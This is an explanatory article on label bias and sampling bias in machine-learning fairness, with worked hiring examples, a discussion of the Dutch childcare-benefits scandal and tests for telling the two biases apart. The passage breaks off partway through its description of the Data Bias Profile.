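# Label bias and sampling bias in machine-learning fairness: how they differ, how to tell them apart and how to correct each

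## Two ways training data can misrepresent a group

Machine-learning systems help employers sort job applications and banks decide who gets a loan. Most of them learn from records of past cases, which can make a social group look less qualified or less creditworthy than it is. In label bias, the outcomes recorded for the group's members are wrong. In sampling bias, also called selection bias or under-representation bias, the outcomes are right but the members on record don't represent the group. Either can lower the group's recorded success rate, sometimes by the same amount, but a correction that suits one can do harm when applied to the other.

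### Features, labels and two groups

A company might want to predict which job applicants would do well. For each past applicant, it has a set of features, x, such as education, years of experience and a test score, and a label, y, which is 1 if the person did well (the positive, or favourable, label) and 0 if not. A classifier is a rule h that uses the features to make a prediction, h(x), of 1 or 0. Supervised classification means choosing such a rule using labelled examples. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data and imposes no fairness condition.

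The applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group B, and B makes up a share r of the population. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have a positive label.

The Bayes-optimal classifier makes the fewest possible errors on the true, uncorrupted population. It still makes some, because two people with identical CVs can have different outcomes. Its error rate, e, is called the irreducible error. Blum and Stangl (2020) use e in *Recovering from Biased Data* to model how true labels arise. They first draw a person, who belongs to group B with probability r, and then apply the Bayes-optimal classifier for that person's group. With probability e, the true label is the opposite of the prediction. The reversed label is still the person's real outcome, not a recording mistake; the features held too little information to predict it.

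That model makes two further assumptions. First, the best classifier selects the same share p of each group and has the same error rate e in each, so both groups have the base rate p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Second, the best rule for group B may differ from the best rule for group A. If one rule were best for both groups, the company could learn it from group A's records, which the model assumes are sound, and ignore group B's corrupted ones. A method achieves recovery when training on the biased data yields the best classifier for the true population.

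### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers began to compare the two biases formally in 2019, when Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated datasets in which they could vary the amount of each bias and still evaluate classifiers against uncorrupted labels. Blum and Stangl proved theorems about which fairness constraints allow training on biased data to recover the classifier that is best on unbiased data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair*, model each bias as a process that turns a fair but unobservable world into the observed dataset, and study what traces that process leaves.

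All three therefore need an assumption about the true population, but the name "we're all equal" refers to different assumptions in different papers. Wick and colleagues use it for the assumption that true labels are independent of group membership, so that base rates are equal. Favier and colleagues call that assumption statistical parity. They use "we're all equal" to mean that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. The groups may still differ overall because their features differ.

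### Label bias

Label bias occurs when recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a more damaging direction, for one group than for another. It changes some of the labels but keeps every person in the data and leaves their features unchanged.

Favier and colleagues represent this with a hidden yes-or-no variable for each record, and the label flips only if the variable is "yes". The chance of a "yes" depends only on the person's group and true label. The definition covers cases where qualified members of B are labelled negative, unqualified members of A are labelled positive, or both.

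Blum and Stangl use a narrower, one-sided version. Only true positives in group B are at risk, and each of them receives a negative label with probability v, the flip rate:

v = P(recorded label = 0 | true label = 1, group B)

Their example is a résumé-scoring system that a company trains on the past scores of a biased hiring manager. Wick and colleagues point to yes-or-no hiring decisions, where the label records what the employer decided and the employer may have let race, age or gender weigh in. A label can also go wrong because it measures a stand-in, as when a US health-care algorithm used the cost of care to represent the need for it. (In work on language models, "label bias" names a model's preference for certain answer words, which is a different matter.)

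Both formal versions assume that, among people with the same group and true label, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the features. This assumption fails if a manager marks down members of group B only in borderline cases, or only when their degree comes from a foreign university. Favier and colleagues call it a simplification needed for the mathematics, and anyone applying their results to a real dataset should consider how far it is from the truth.

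### Sampling bias and its forms

Sampling bias is present when a person's appearance in the data depends on group membership, alone or together with the label or the features. The labels that do appear may all be correct. Two retention rates describe the simpler cases:

b+ = P(record stays in the data | true label = 1, group B)

b- = P(record stays in the data | true label = 0, group B)

Uniform under-sampling means that b+ and b- are equal and below 1. Members of B are missing at the same rate whatever their label and features, so those who remain are a smaller but representative sample of the group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, study this form by deleting some or, in the extreme case, all of the disadvantaged group from the training set.

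Label-dependent under-sampling means that b+ and b- differ, and b+ is usually lower. In the basic version of Blum and Stangl's "under-representation bias", every true negative in B stays and each true positive drops out with probability 1 − b+. This could happen in hiring if strong candidates from B have other options and never apply. This bias changes the mix of successes and failures in the group as well as the group's size. Ceccon and colleagues' "underrepresentation" changes only the size, so findings about one can't be assumed to hold for the other, despite the similar names.

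Two numbers are not enough to describe feature-dependent sampling, because the chance of staying in the data varies with x. Wick and colleagues define selection bias broadly enough to include selecting records on an attribute that happens to correlate with the group or the label. Their example is COMPAS, a widely used dataset of risk scores from the US courts. It covers people from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014 whom the courts had scored at a particular stage, and each of those conditions can introduce an unintended correlation. In their experiments, though, they inject only a label-dependent form. Favier and colleagues exclude feature-dependence by assumption, so their "selection bias" covers only the uniform and label-dependent forms.

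Selective labels arise when outcomes are known only for people who received a particular earlier decision. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. It has the features of the applicants it refused, but no labels for them. Blum and Stangl describe their own model as related to this problem, and the effect can be similar. But the bank knows whom it is missing, and several correction methods use that information, which a company lacks when its best candidates never applied.

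### Both biases together

Real datasets can have both biases, and Blum and Stangl's general model combines them. It first removes examples from group B at rates that depend on their true labels, then mislabels some of the remaining true positives as negative. Of group B's true positives, a share b+(1 − v) enters the data correctly labelled, a share b+v enters labelled negative, and a share 1 − b+ is missing. Of its true negatives, a share b- enters correctly labelled and the rest are missing. Group A's records are accurate throughout.

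| Symbol | Meaning | In Blum and Stangl |
|---|---|---|
| r | Group B's share of the population | r |
| e | Error rate of the best classifier on the true population | η |
| v | Probability that a true positive in B carries a negative label | ν |
| b+ | Probability that a true positive in B stays in the data | βPOS |
| b- | Probability that a true negative in B stays in the data | βNEG |

Other papers use the same letters differently. Ceccon and colleagues use r for the share of the disadvantaged group that remains after deletion and f for the flip rate.

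### The Dutch childcare-benefits case

Between April 2013 and November 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score applications for rent and childcare benefits, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros and that the office treated a missing signature as reason enough to reclaim everything. Harsh rules and rigid readings of the law also did damage in the wider scandal, which affected tens of thousands of parents, caregivers and children. The Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

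Favier and colleagues give the case as an example of sampling bias. They say the training data came from a fraud register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which relied heavily on tips from the public. If Dutch citizens report non-Dutch neighbours more readily than Dutch ones, non-Dutch offenders will be overrepresented in the register.

The mechanism is plausible, but official documents suggest that tips played a much smaller part. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority's report on the register, counts 542,284 entries. Of these, 9% are in the section for tips, some of which came from the police, and 71% are in the section for suspected fraud in returns and applications. Benefits staff entered only about a tenth of the messages they received. The register did play some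 role in the model, since ministers told parliament that the office had used it in 2013 for the model's initial filling. But according to the fullest description of the training data, in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the first examples came mostly from applications that staff had already reviewed by hand and found correct or incorrect. The office later added applications selected by the model and others drawn at random.

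Selective labels are therefore the better explanation. An application had a verdict only if a person, or eventually the model, had selected it for review. Here a correct application is the positive label and non-Dutch applicants are group B. If staff mostly opened the non-Dutch files that looked suspicious, correct applications from that group were missing from the data more often than incorrect ones, which puts b+ below b-. According to the letter, the weight of the nationality indicator shrank over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and the office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. This is only weak evidence for selective labels, because the state secretary also suggests that better help for applicants, some of it in other languages, may have reduced their errors.

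The labels were doubtful too. According to the letter, the office sometimes cut a benefit wrongly because it had failed to file an applicant's documents properly. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a study of 9,084 people whom the benefits office had entered in the fraud register, estimates that reviewers reached the verdict "unlawful" for 64% of them. That verdict meant only that the person had no right to the amount received. It did not establish intent, so it is not a fraud label. Such errors are label bias only if they affected one group more than others.

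A later Dutch system raises the same two problems. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, notes that Amsterdam trained a model for welfare applications on past investigations. Caseworkers may have been quicker to wrongly mark non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, and the people in the training data differed considerably from the people who apply.

### Four fairness criteria

A fairness constraint is a condition that the classifier must meet while training minimizes its errors. Four constraints are the most common in work on biased data. In the formulas, "| A" restricts the probability to members of group A.

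Demographic parity requires that

P(h(x) = 1 | A) = P(h(x) = 1 | B)

The company selects the same share of each group, whatever the labels are. This idea underlies the four-fifths rule in US law, which compares an employer's selection rates for different groups.

Equal opportunity requires that

P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, B)

Among people who would do well in the job, the same share gets through in both groups. This share is the true positive rate.

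Equalized odds keeps that equation and adds a second one for people who would not do well:

P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, B)

The false positive rates must now match as well, so the same proportion of unsuccessful members is wrongly accepted in each group.

Calibration turns the question around and starts from the score, s, that the classifier assigns:

P(y = 1 | score = s, A) = P(y = 1 | score = s, B), for every score s

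Among people with the same score, the share of positives must be the same in both groups, so that an employer can interpret the score the same way for everyone. A classifier that outputs only yes or no has two scores, 1 and 0, and this condition must hold for each.

These formulas refer to the true population, but during training the company can check them only against the records it has. Demographic parity needs only predictions and group membership, so wrong labels do not directly affect the check, but a distorted selection of people can. The other three formulas contain y, so a company that imposes one of them on mislabelled data equalises rates computed from the wrong labels.

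## What each kind of bias changes in the data

Suppose the company has records of 5,600 past applicants, 4,200 from group A and 1,400 from group B, so r = 1/4. In each group, half the applicants have strong features and half have weak ones. The label is positive for 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones, so both groups have a base rate of 50%. The best classifier selects the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones. It is wrong about one applicant in five, so e = 0.2.

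Strong applicants from group B may have a different mix of degrees and experience than strong applicants from group A. The classifier takes group membership as an input, so it can apply a different rule to each group.

Group A's records are accurate. The table shows group B's records without bias and under each kind of bias.

| Group B's records | Strong: positives | Weak: positives | Whole group: positives | Recorded base rate |
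|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 560 of 700 (80%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 700 of 1,400 | 50% |
| Label bias, v = 0.4 | 336 of 700 (48%) | 84 of 700 (12%) | 420 of 1,400 | 30% |
| Sampling bias, b+ = 3/7 and b- = 1 | 240 of 380 (63%) | 60 of 620 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

Under label bias, 280 people who did well are labeled negative. Under sampling bias, 400 people who did well are missing from the data, and everyone who remains is labeled correctly. The base rates are 50% for A and 30% for B in both cases, so an analyst can't tell the two biases apart by comparing base rates alone.

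The two biases affect ordinary training differently, because it gives each combination of group and features the label that is more common in the records. Under label bias, selecting B's strong applicants would produce 364 errors on the records and rejecting them only 336, so the classifier rejects everyone in B. Its true error rate in that group rises from 20% to 50%, and it rejects 560 more good applicants. Under sampling bias, selecting the strong applicants produces 140 errors and rejecting them 240, so ordinary training still finds the best classifier.

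### Scaling the probability, scaling the odds

The difference comes from two formulas that Favier and colleagues derive. Let s be the true probability that a member of B with features x has a positive label. Under label bias, a recorded positive is either a true positive whose label survived or a true negative whose label flipped. If w is the probability that a true negative in B is recorded as positive, then

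recorded probability = (1 − v)s + w(1 − s)

The recorded probability is a linear function of s. In the running example, labels flip in only one direction, so w = 0 and the recorded probability is (1 − v)s. Here 1 − v is 0.6, so 80% becomes 48% and 20% becomes 12%. No member of B can have a recorded probability above 60%, even when s is 100%.

For sampling bias, take everyone in B with the same features. A share b+ × s of them are positives who stay in the data, and a share b- × (1 − s) are negatives who stay. Dividing one by the other gives the recorded odds, meaning the number of positives for each negative:

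recorded odds = (b+ / b-) × s / (1 − s)

The factor b+/b- is the same for every member of B, and here it is 3/7. The strong applicants' odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, which matches the 240 positives and 140 negatives in the table. The weak applicants' odds fall from 1:4 to 3:28. Someone who was certain to do well still has a recorded probability of 100%, so this bias imposes no ceiling. Some tests for telling the biases apart use the fact that one changes the probabilities along a straight line, while the other multiplies the odds by a constant factor.

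The same arithmetic, applied to the whole group, gives the same base rate under both processes. Label bias multiplies the original 50% by 0.6, which gives 30%. Sampling bias multiplies the original odds of 1 to 1 by 3/7, which gives odds of 3 to 7, or 30%.

Unlike label bias, sampling bias also changes the mix of features. Strong applicants make up half of B but only 38% of the biased records, because more of them have positive labels and so more of their records are lost. Favier and colleagues prove that whenever b+ is below b- and the features carry some information about the label, the people who remain have a lower average true probability than the group's true base rate. Here the average is 0.38 × 80% + 0.62 × 20%, or 42.8%. Even if the company could restore the true probability of everyone on record, group B would still look about seven points worse than group A. Under label bias, restoring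 the true probabilities would close the gap completely, because all 1,400 people are still in the data.

### Both biases at once

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, combine the two processes in one formula. They use Blum and Stangl's general model, in which people drop out before any labels flip. Among people in B with the same features, the correctly labelled positives are a share (1 − v) × b+ × s, and everyone who remains is a share b+ × s + b- × (1 − s). Dividing the first quantity by the second, and writing c for b-/b+, gives

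recorded probability = (1 − v)s / ((1 − c)s + c)

Setting c = 1 gives the label-bias formula, and setting v = 0 gives the odds formula rewritten as a probability. If both biases in the running example affected group B, 144 of its 380 remaining strong applicants (38%) and 36 of the 620 weak ones (6%) would have a positive label, for a recorded base rate of 18%.

The probabilities depend only on the ratio of the retention rates. Losing half of the positives and none of the negatives gives the same probabilities as losing three quarters of the positives and half of the negatives. Estimating b+ and b- separately requires outside information, such as the group's true size.

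The order of the two steps also matters. Suppose the mislabelling came first, and people then dropped out according to their recorded label instead of their true one. The 336 recorded positives among the strong applicants would shrink to 144, as before, but all 364 recorded negatives would stay, so the strong applicants' recorded probability would be 28% instead of 38%. This could happen if a manager scored the CVs and somebody later deleted files based on the scores. An analyst should work out which step came first before using the formula.

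For any v below 1 and any c, a higher true probability gives a higher recorded one. Sharma and Deshpande prove this for several kinds of bias, and Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) had already shown it for a broad family of corrupted labels in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. So with enough data, a model trained on the biased records still ranks the members of B correctly against one another, but the bias lowers their scores relative to group A's and to any fixed cut-off.

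### When ordinary training fails

Ordinary training selects a person whose recorded probability is above 1/2. The formulas show what this demands of a member of B in terms of the true probability:

- under label bias, s must exceed 1 / (2(1 − v)), which is 0.83 in the running example;
- under sampling bias, s must exceed c / (1 + c), which is 0.70.

For members of A, the threshold is still 0.50. B's strong applicants, at 0.80, are above B's threshold under sampling bias but below it under label bias. With both biases, B's threshold is c / (1 − 2v + c), or 0.92.

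The example's label bias is only just strong enough to make ordinary training reject B's strong applicants. This happens once v exceeds 3/8, when the recorded base rate has fallen to about 31%. Sampling bias has the same effect only when b+/b- drops below 1/4, which puts the recorded base rate under 20%. At a recorded base rate of 25%, ordinary training would therefore reject B's strong applicants under label bias but select them under sampling bias.

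The irreducible error e also matters, but differently for each bias. Blum and Stangl illustrate sampling bias with e = 1/3 and b+ = 1/3. Among the people whom the best classifier would select, positives at first outnumber negatives by 2 to 1, but removing two thirds of the positives leaves negatives in the majority. If e were zero, this group would contain no negatives, so sampling bias could not mislead ordinary training as long as enough positives remained to learn from. Label bias still could, because it gives some positives a negative label. If v were above 1/2, most of the people who deserved selection would have a negative label, even though the features predicted the true outcome perfectly.

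All of this assumes a cut-off of 1/2. If a company instead filled a fixed number of posts with the highest-scoring applicants, sampling bias would no longer be harmless in the running example. Suppose a new pool of the same size and make-up applied for 2,000 posts. The 2,100 strong applicants from A, scored at 80%, would fill all of them. B's strong applicants are just as good but would get none, whether the model scored them at 48% or 63%.

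### Which measurements survive

The next table shows several rates for group B that an auditor would usually calculate from the records, using the best rule, "select the strong". Precision is the share of selected people who have a positive label.

| Group B's records | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
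| Label bias | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sampling bias | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Group A's values are always those in the top row. Wherever group B's value differs, the records show a gap between the groups that does not exist in the population, and the best classifier would violate a fairness constraint on that quantity.

Neither bias changes the true positive rate. Of the people in B who did well, 560 are strong and 140 are weak, a ratio of 4 to 1. Label bias reduces these numbers to 336 and 84, and sampling bias reduces them to 240 and 60, but the ratio stays the same. Blum and Stangl use the same argument to show that the rate also stays the same when the two biases occur together.

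This result depends on the flips going only one way. If the company also recorded 10% of B's true negatives as positives, there would be 490 recorded positives. The rule would select 350 of them, and the recorded true positive rate would fall to 0.71. Sharma and Deshpande give the general relation, in which the recorded true positive rate is an average of the actual true positive rate and the false positive rate, weighted by the shares of recorded positives that are genuine and false. When the only flips are from positive to negative, every recorded positive is genuine, so the recorded rate equals the actual one.

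Sampling bias leaves the false positive rate at 140 of 700, or 0.20. The rate would stay the same even if b- were below 1, because the same proportion of negatives would be missing among strong and weak applicants. Label bias adds 280 mislabelled people to the 700 true negatives. The rule selects 20% of the true negatives but 80% of the mislabelled people, so the recorded rate rises to 364 of 980, or 0.37. The 224 extra "false positives" are good applicants whom the classifier was right to select, so the higher rate does not mean that it has become more lenient.

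The selection rate is calculated without labels, so label bias cannot affect it. Sampling bias lowers it to 380 of 1,000, because strong applicants are missing from the data more often than weak ones.

Both biases change precision exactly as the two formulas predict, because precision for this rule is the recorded probability of a strong applicant. Label bias multiplies the probability of 0.80 by 0.6, while sampling bias multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7.

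Overall accuracy is unreliable under label bias. On those records, the best rule has an error rate of 32% in group B and rejecting everyone has an error rate of 30%, so the worse rule looks better. Menon and colleagues show that this problem can be avoided by using balanced error, the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of positives whom the rule rejects). Label bias moves every classifier's balanced error towards 1/2 by the same proportion, which changes the values but not their order. In the example, the best rule's balanced error rises from 0.20 to 0.29, still well below the 0.50 for rejecting everyone. Label bias has the same effect on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. However, the rule with the lowest balanced error is guaranteed to be the most accurate only when the true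 base rate is 50%, as it is here.

### When the bias depends on features

The table relies on the assumption that, among people with the same true label, flips and omissions do not depend on the features. This assumption fails if a manager is harsher on weak CVs, or if the strongest candidates are the least likely to apply.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what an analyst can still conclude about wrong labels without this assumption. It studies risk scores in criminal justice, where the records show arrests but the outcome of interest is reoffending. The analyst assumes a total number of hidden positives but nothing about who they are. The analyst can then find only upper and lower limits for the true rates, by working out what the rates would be if the rule selected as many of the hidden positives as possible and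 if it selected as few as possible.

In the running example, the limits are wide. Group B's records contain 336 positives among the strong and 84 among the weak, and another 280 positives are hidden. If all 280 are strong, the rule's true positive rate is 0.88 and its false positive rate is 0.12. If all 280 are weak, the true positive rate is 0.48 and the false positive rate is 0.52. The true precision could be anything from 0.48 to 0.88. The records are identical in every case, so nobody can tell from them which is right.

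Fogliato and colleagues also show that the recorded true positive rate is correct exactly when the rule selects hidden positives at the same rate as recorded ones. This condition is weaker than requiring label errors to be completely independent of the features, and an analyst can sometimes judge whether it is plausible. In the example, it would require 224 of the hidden positives to be strong and 56 weak. If the manager mostly marked down people with weak CVs, too many of the hidden positives would be weak, and the recorded rate of 0.80 would be too high.

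Sampling that depends on features can reverse the pattern in the table. Suppose half of the strong candidates in B never apply, regardless of how they would have done, while all the weak ones do. The records then contain 350 strong applicants, 280 of them positive, and 700 weak ones, 140 of them positive. A strong applicant still has an 80% chance of a positive label, so precision, which both biases distorted in the table, is correct here, and ordinary training still finds the best rule. But the true positive rate, which looked like the most robust number in the table, is wrong. It falls to 280 of 420, or 0.67, and the false positive rate falls to 70 of 630, or 0.11. An auditor needs to know something about why people are missing before relying on either precision or the true positive rate.

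### Uniform under-sampling

If b+ and b- are equal, the factor on the odds is 1 and the recorded probabilities for group B don't change. Keeping half of the group at random would leave about 280 positives among 350 strong applicants and 70 among 350 weak ones. All four rates in the table would be correct, apart from chance variation. With unlimited data and a separate rule for each group, this bias would do no harm, but companies have limited data and often fit one model to everyone.

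Limited data makes estimates less reliable. If only seven of B's strong applicants were left, there would be about a 3% chance that most of them were negatives, and ordinary training would then reject B's strong applicants. That risk is small with only two types of applicant, but a real dataset divides people by dozens of features, and many combinations may have few or no members of B.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this effect from other causes of unequal error. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

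- noise, which no classifier using the same features can remove, and which corresponds to e here;
- variance, which comes from the model changing with the particular sample that it learned from;
- bias in the statistical sense, which is the error of a model that cannot fit the group's pattern even on average.

Uniform under-sampling raises the variance but does not change the noise. Chen and colleagues assume that a group's error falls as k × n^(−t) + d, where n is the group's number of training records and d is the error that would remain with unlimited data. This curve fitted the group error rates in their experiments well. If t were 1/2, losing three quarters of a group's records would double the part of its error that more data could remove.

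*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) points out that a group making up 5% of the population is likely to get a less robust model even from a perfectly representative sample. Checking that B's share of the records matches its share of the population is therefore not enough, because the model's reliability for B depends on how many people from B are in the data.

The other kind of harm arises when one model has to serve both groups. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) states that the better-represented groups "will dominate the learning algorithm". Suppose the company in the running example now hides group membership from the classifier, and 600 of group A's weak applicants have the same features as B's strong ones, perhaps a long career at small firms. Of the 600, 120 are positive. Together with B's 560 positives out of 700, they make 680 out of 1,300, or 52%, so the classifier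 selects everyone with those features. If the company then loses a random half of group B's records, the total becomes 400 out of 950, or 42%, and the classifier rejects them all. The probabilities within each group have not changed, but group A now makes up a larger share of the people with those features.

How often this happens depends on how much the groups' best rules differ. Ceccon and colleagues removed 20%, 80% and then all of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, and measured the gap in true positive rates on test data that still included everyone. On Folktables, where the task was to predict employment from US census data, the gap stayed at 0.05 throughout. On Adult, an older census dataset about income, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.09 when 80% of the women were removed, but reached 0.21 when all of them were. On a set of chest X-rays, removing all the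 women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. Adult and the X-rays were the only datasets with a statistically significant increase, but removing all the unmarried people from Adult narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people from 0.36 to 0.29.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that fairness research has overemphasised under-representation in training data, and there is good evidence for this in datasets like theirs. But if a model can learn nothing from a group and still serve it about as well as before, the rule it learned from the other group must already suit both. Blum and Stangl's model excludes that situation. Where the groups' best rules differ, as in the small-firms example, losing members of B at random can still do serious damage.

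## How to tell which bias is present

Group B's recorded base rate is 30% under either bias, so diagnosing the bias requires other evidence. A good procedure is to find out how the records were produced, then test the dataset, then look for evidence outside it. The records' history comes first because every test on the data depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data.

### How the records came about

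The company should find out who assigned each label and whether that person knew the applicant's group. A manager's rating leaves more room for label bias than a count of completed sales does. If the label stands in for something else, the company should ask whether it does so equally well for both groups. It should also check whether different people labelled the two groups. If one strict office handled most of group B's applicants, its strictness would produce wrong labels for B even if nobody there cared about group membership.

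The next step is to ask who could have been in the data but isn't. The company might have advertised in places that few members of B visit, filtered out some CVs automatically or deleted old files. It can detect deletions by comparing its files with its log of applications, but the log doesn't include people who never applied.

The last step is to find out whose outcomes were never observed and how the dataset treats those people. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, describes how unobserved outcomes arise in medicine. Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they choose to test, and the choice depends partly on clinical information that the model never receives. Suppose that doctors test everyone in group A but do not test 40% of the people in group B who have the disease, and that "has the disease"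 is the positive label because it leads to treatment. The same testing can produce either bias, depending on how the hospital handles untested patients. If it records them as healthy, the result is label bias with v = 0.4. If it leaves them out, the result is sampling bias with b+ = 0.6, and b- depends on how many healthy people also went untested.

### Comparing ratios between the groups

Label bias multiplies probabilities by a constant, while sampling bias multiplies odds by a constant. An analyst can't observe the true probabilities for group B but can take them from group A's records, assuming those records are accurate and people with equal features have equal prospects regardless of group. The analyst then divides B's recorded probability by A's for each type of applicant, and does the same with the odds.

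| Dataset | Applicants | Positive in A | Positive in B | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Strong | 80% | 48% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Label bias | Weak | 20% | 12% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sampling bias | Strong | 80% | 63% | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Sampling bias | Weak | 20% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.43 |

In the mislabelled data, the ratio of probabilities is 0.6 for both types, which gives a flip rate of 0.4, while the ratio of odds differs between the types. In the sampled data, the ratio of odds is 3/7 for both types, which equals b+/b-, and the ratio of probabilities differs between them.

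Real records would also vary by chance, but this dataset is large enough for the test to work. On a log scale, the two probability ratios in the sampled data are 3.6 standard errors apart, and the two odds ratios in the mislabelled data are 5.4 apart. A standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation.

With dozens of features, few people match exactly, so Favier and colleagues suggest using a model's scores instead. The analyst scores each person twice, once as a member of A and once as a member of B. A strong linear correlation between the two sets of scores suggests label bias, while one between the corresponding odds suggests sampling bias. However, a correlation coefficient can miss the difference. If applicants' true probabilities ran evenly from 10% to 90%, the example's sampling bias would bend the relation between the scores into a curve, yet their correlation would still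 be 0.98. Plotting the pairs of scores is safer. The model's scores must also match the recorded frequencies in each group, or the plot will show the model's errors.

The plot can also reveal label flips in both directions. If some of B's true negatives are labeled positive, the points still form a straight line, but the line starts above zero, at the rate w of those flips. Two points always fit a straight line, so with only two types of applicant, the evidence comes from where the line starts. The line through the sampled data starts at minus 8%. A flip rate can't be negative, so this also rules out two-way label bias confined to group B.

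When both biases are present, neither ratio stays constant. Rearranging Sharma and Deshpande's combined formula, where c is b-/b+, gives a relation that an analyst can still use:

1 / recorded probability = ((1 − c) + c/s) / (1 − v)

Plotting 1 divided by B's recorded probability against 1/s should therefore give a straight line. In the version of the example with both biases, the slope is 3.89 and the intercept is −2.22. Their sum is 1/(1 − v), or 1.67, so v is 0.4. Multiplying the slope by 1 − v, or 0.6, gives c = 7/3. The analyst can calculate these values from two types of applicant but needs at least a third to check whether the formula fits.

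All of this assumes that applicants with the same features have the same prospects in both groups. That holds in the example for the categories "strong" and "weak", but it may not hold for individual CVs. In the earlier case, a CV showing a long career at small firms marked a weak applicant in A and a strong one in B. Label bias would lower B's recorded probability from 80% to 48%, which is still 2.4 times A's 20%, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the labels favoured group B.

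### The ceiling test

An analyst may reject that assumption but still believe that the groups have equal base rates. If A's records are accurate, B's true base rate is then 50%, and one-way label bias would need a flip rate of v = 0.4 to produce the recorded rate of 30%. Under the label-bias formula, no recorded probability can exceed 1 − v, which is 60% here. B's strong applicants have a recorded positive rate of 63% in the sampled data, so v = 0.4 cannot explain those records.

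The explanation still fails if labels also flip in the other direction. If true negatives were labeled positive at rate w, true positives would have to be mislabeled more often to keep the base rate at 30%, and the ceiling would fall to 0.6 − w.

However, with only 380 strong applicants on record, the standard error of the 63% is about 2.5 points, so a result three points above the ceiling could easily be due to chance. The test is more convincing when the features identify some people who are almost certain to do well. If a few hundred members of B had a true probability of 95%, sampling bias would leave their observed rate at 89%, far above anything label bias could produce here.

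Favier and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require accurate records for group A. For label bias to be possible, the shared base rate must lie within these limits for each group:

- at least 1 − (share of recorded negatives) / (highest recorded probability of a negative label);
- at most (share of recorded positives) / (highest recorded probability of a positive label).

In the sampled data, the limits on the true base rate are 0.375 and 0.625 for A and 0.225 and 0.475 for B. A true base rate of 0.5 is outside B's range, as the simple ceiling test showed. But both ranges include every value from 0.375 to 0.475, so label bias is still possible if A's labels might be too generous.

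The choice of assumption can reverse the conclusion about whether label bias is present. One of the small datasets that Favier and colleagues constructed records a degree and an outcome for 63 men and 37 women. Nobody with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label. The rate of positive labels is 3/4 for men and 1/2 for women with a master's degree, and 1 for men and 2/3 for women with a doctorate. Women's probability is always two thirds of men's, which is exactly what label bias would produce if people with the same degree had the same prospects. If we instead assume equal base rates, label bias is impossible, because the base rate would have to be 5/7 given the men's figures but could be at most 15/37 given the women's. A finding that the data fit label bias is therefore incomplete unless it names the assumption.

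Favier and colleagues call some of these conditions "unrealistically strict" and say that practical use would require relaxing them. The tests also require exact knowledge of the recorded probability for every combination of features. The highest recorded probability is especially hard to estimate, because a search across many small cells, each holding one combination, tends to pick a cell whose rate is high by chance. The analyst should choose the cells using one half of the data and estimate their probabilities on the other.

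### Why the data cannot rule out sampling bias

Label-dependent sampling has no matching test under equal base rates. Favier and colleagues prove that some set of retention rates can always reproduce the recorded data. An analyst chooses b+/b- to account for the gap in base rates, then inverts the odds formula to get a true probability for each person.

Sampling bias could easily explain the mislabelled data too. Suppose the 1,400 records, 420 of them positive, came from a sample that kept 3/7 of the group's positives (b+ = 3/7) and all of its negatives (b- = 1). The group would originally have had 980 positives and 980 negatives, a base rate of 50%. The true probability of being positive would have been 68% for its strong applicants and 24% for its weak ones. Those values differ from group A's 80% and 20%, but equal base rates do not require them to match.

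Assuming that applicants with equal features have equal prospects would also refute the story, because that fixes the probabilities at 80% and 20%. A headcount would refute it too, because the story requires at least 1,960 applicants from group B and the application log contains 1,400.

An analyst who concludes that label bias is present may still not know how large it is. If group A's labels may be wrong, the mislabelled data are consistent with any shared base rate from 37.5% to 62.5%. With one-way flips in group B, v could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.52. Favier and colleagues point out that the analyst cannot choose among the possible corrections from the data alone.

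### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose a set of measures that need no trusted outside data, and call the result a Data Bias Profile. One of them, the Representation Difference, is group A's share of the records minus group B's. It is 0.50 in both the accurate and the mislabelled data, and 0.62 in the sampled data. The higher number suggests under-sampling only if the company knows that B makes up a quarter of the population. The company also can't tell from it which members of B are missing, since losing 400 of them at random would give the same 0.62.

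To detect label bias, the profile uses the Separation Difference. It is the average of two gaps, with tied scores counting as half:

- the within-group gap is A's AUC minus B's AUC;
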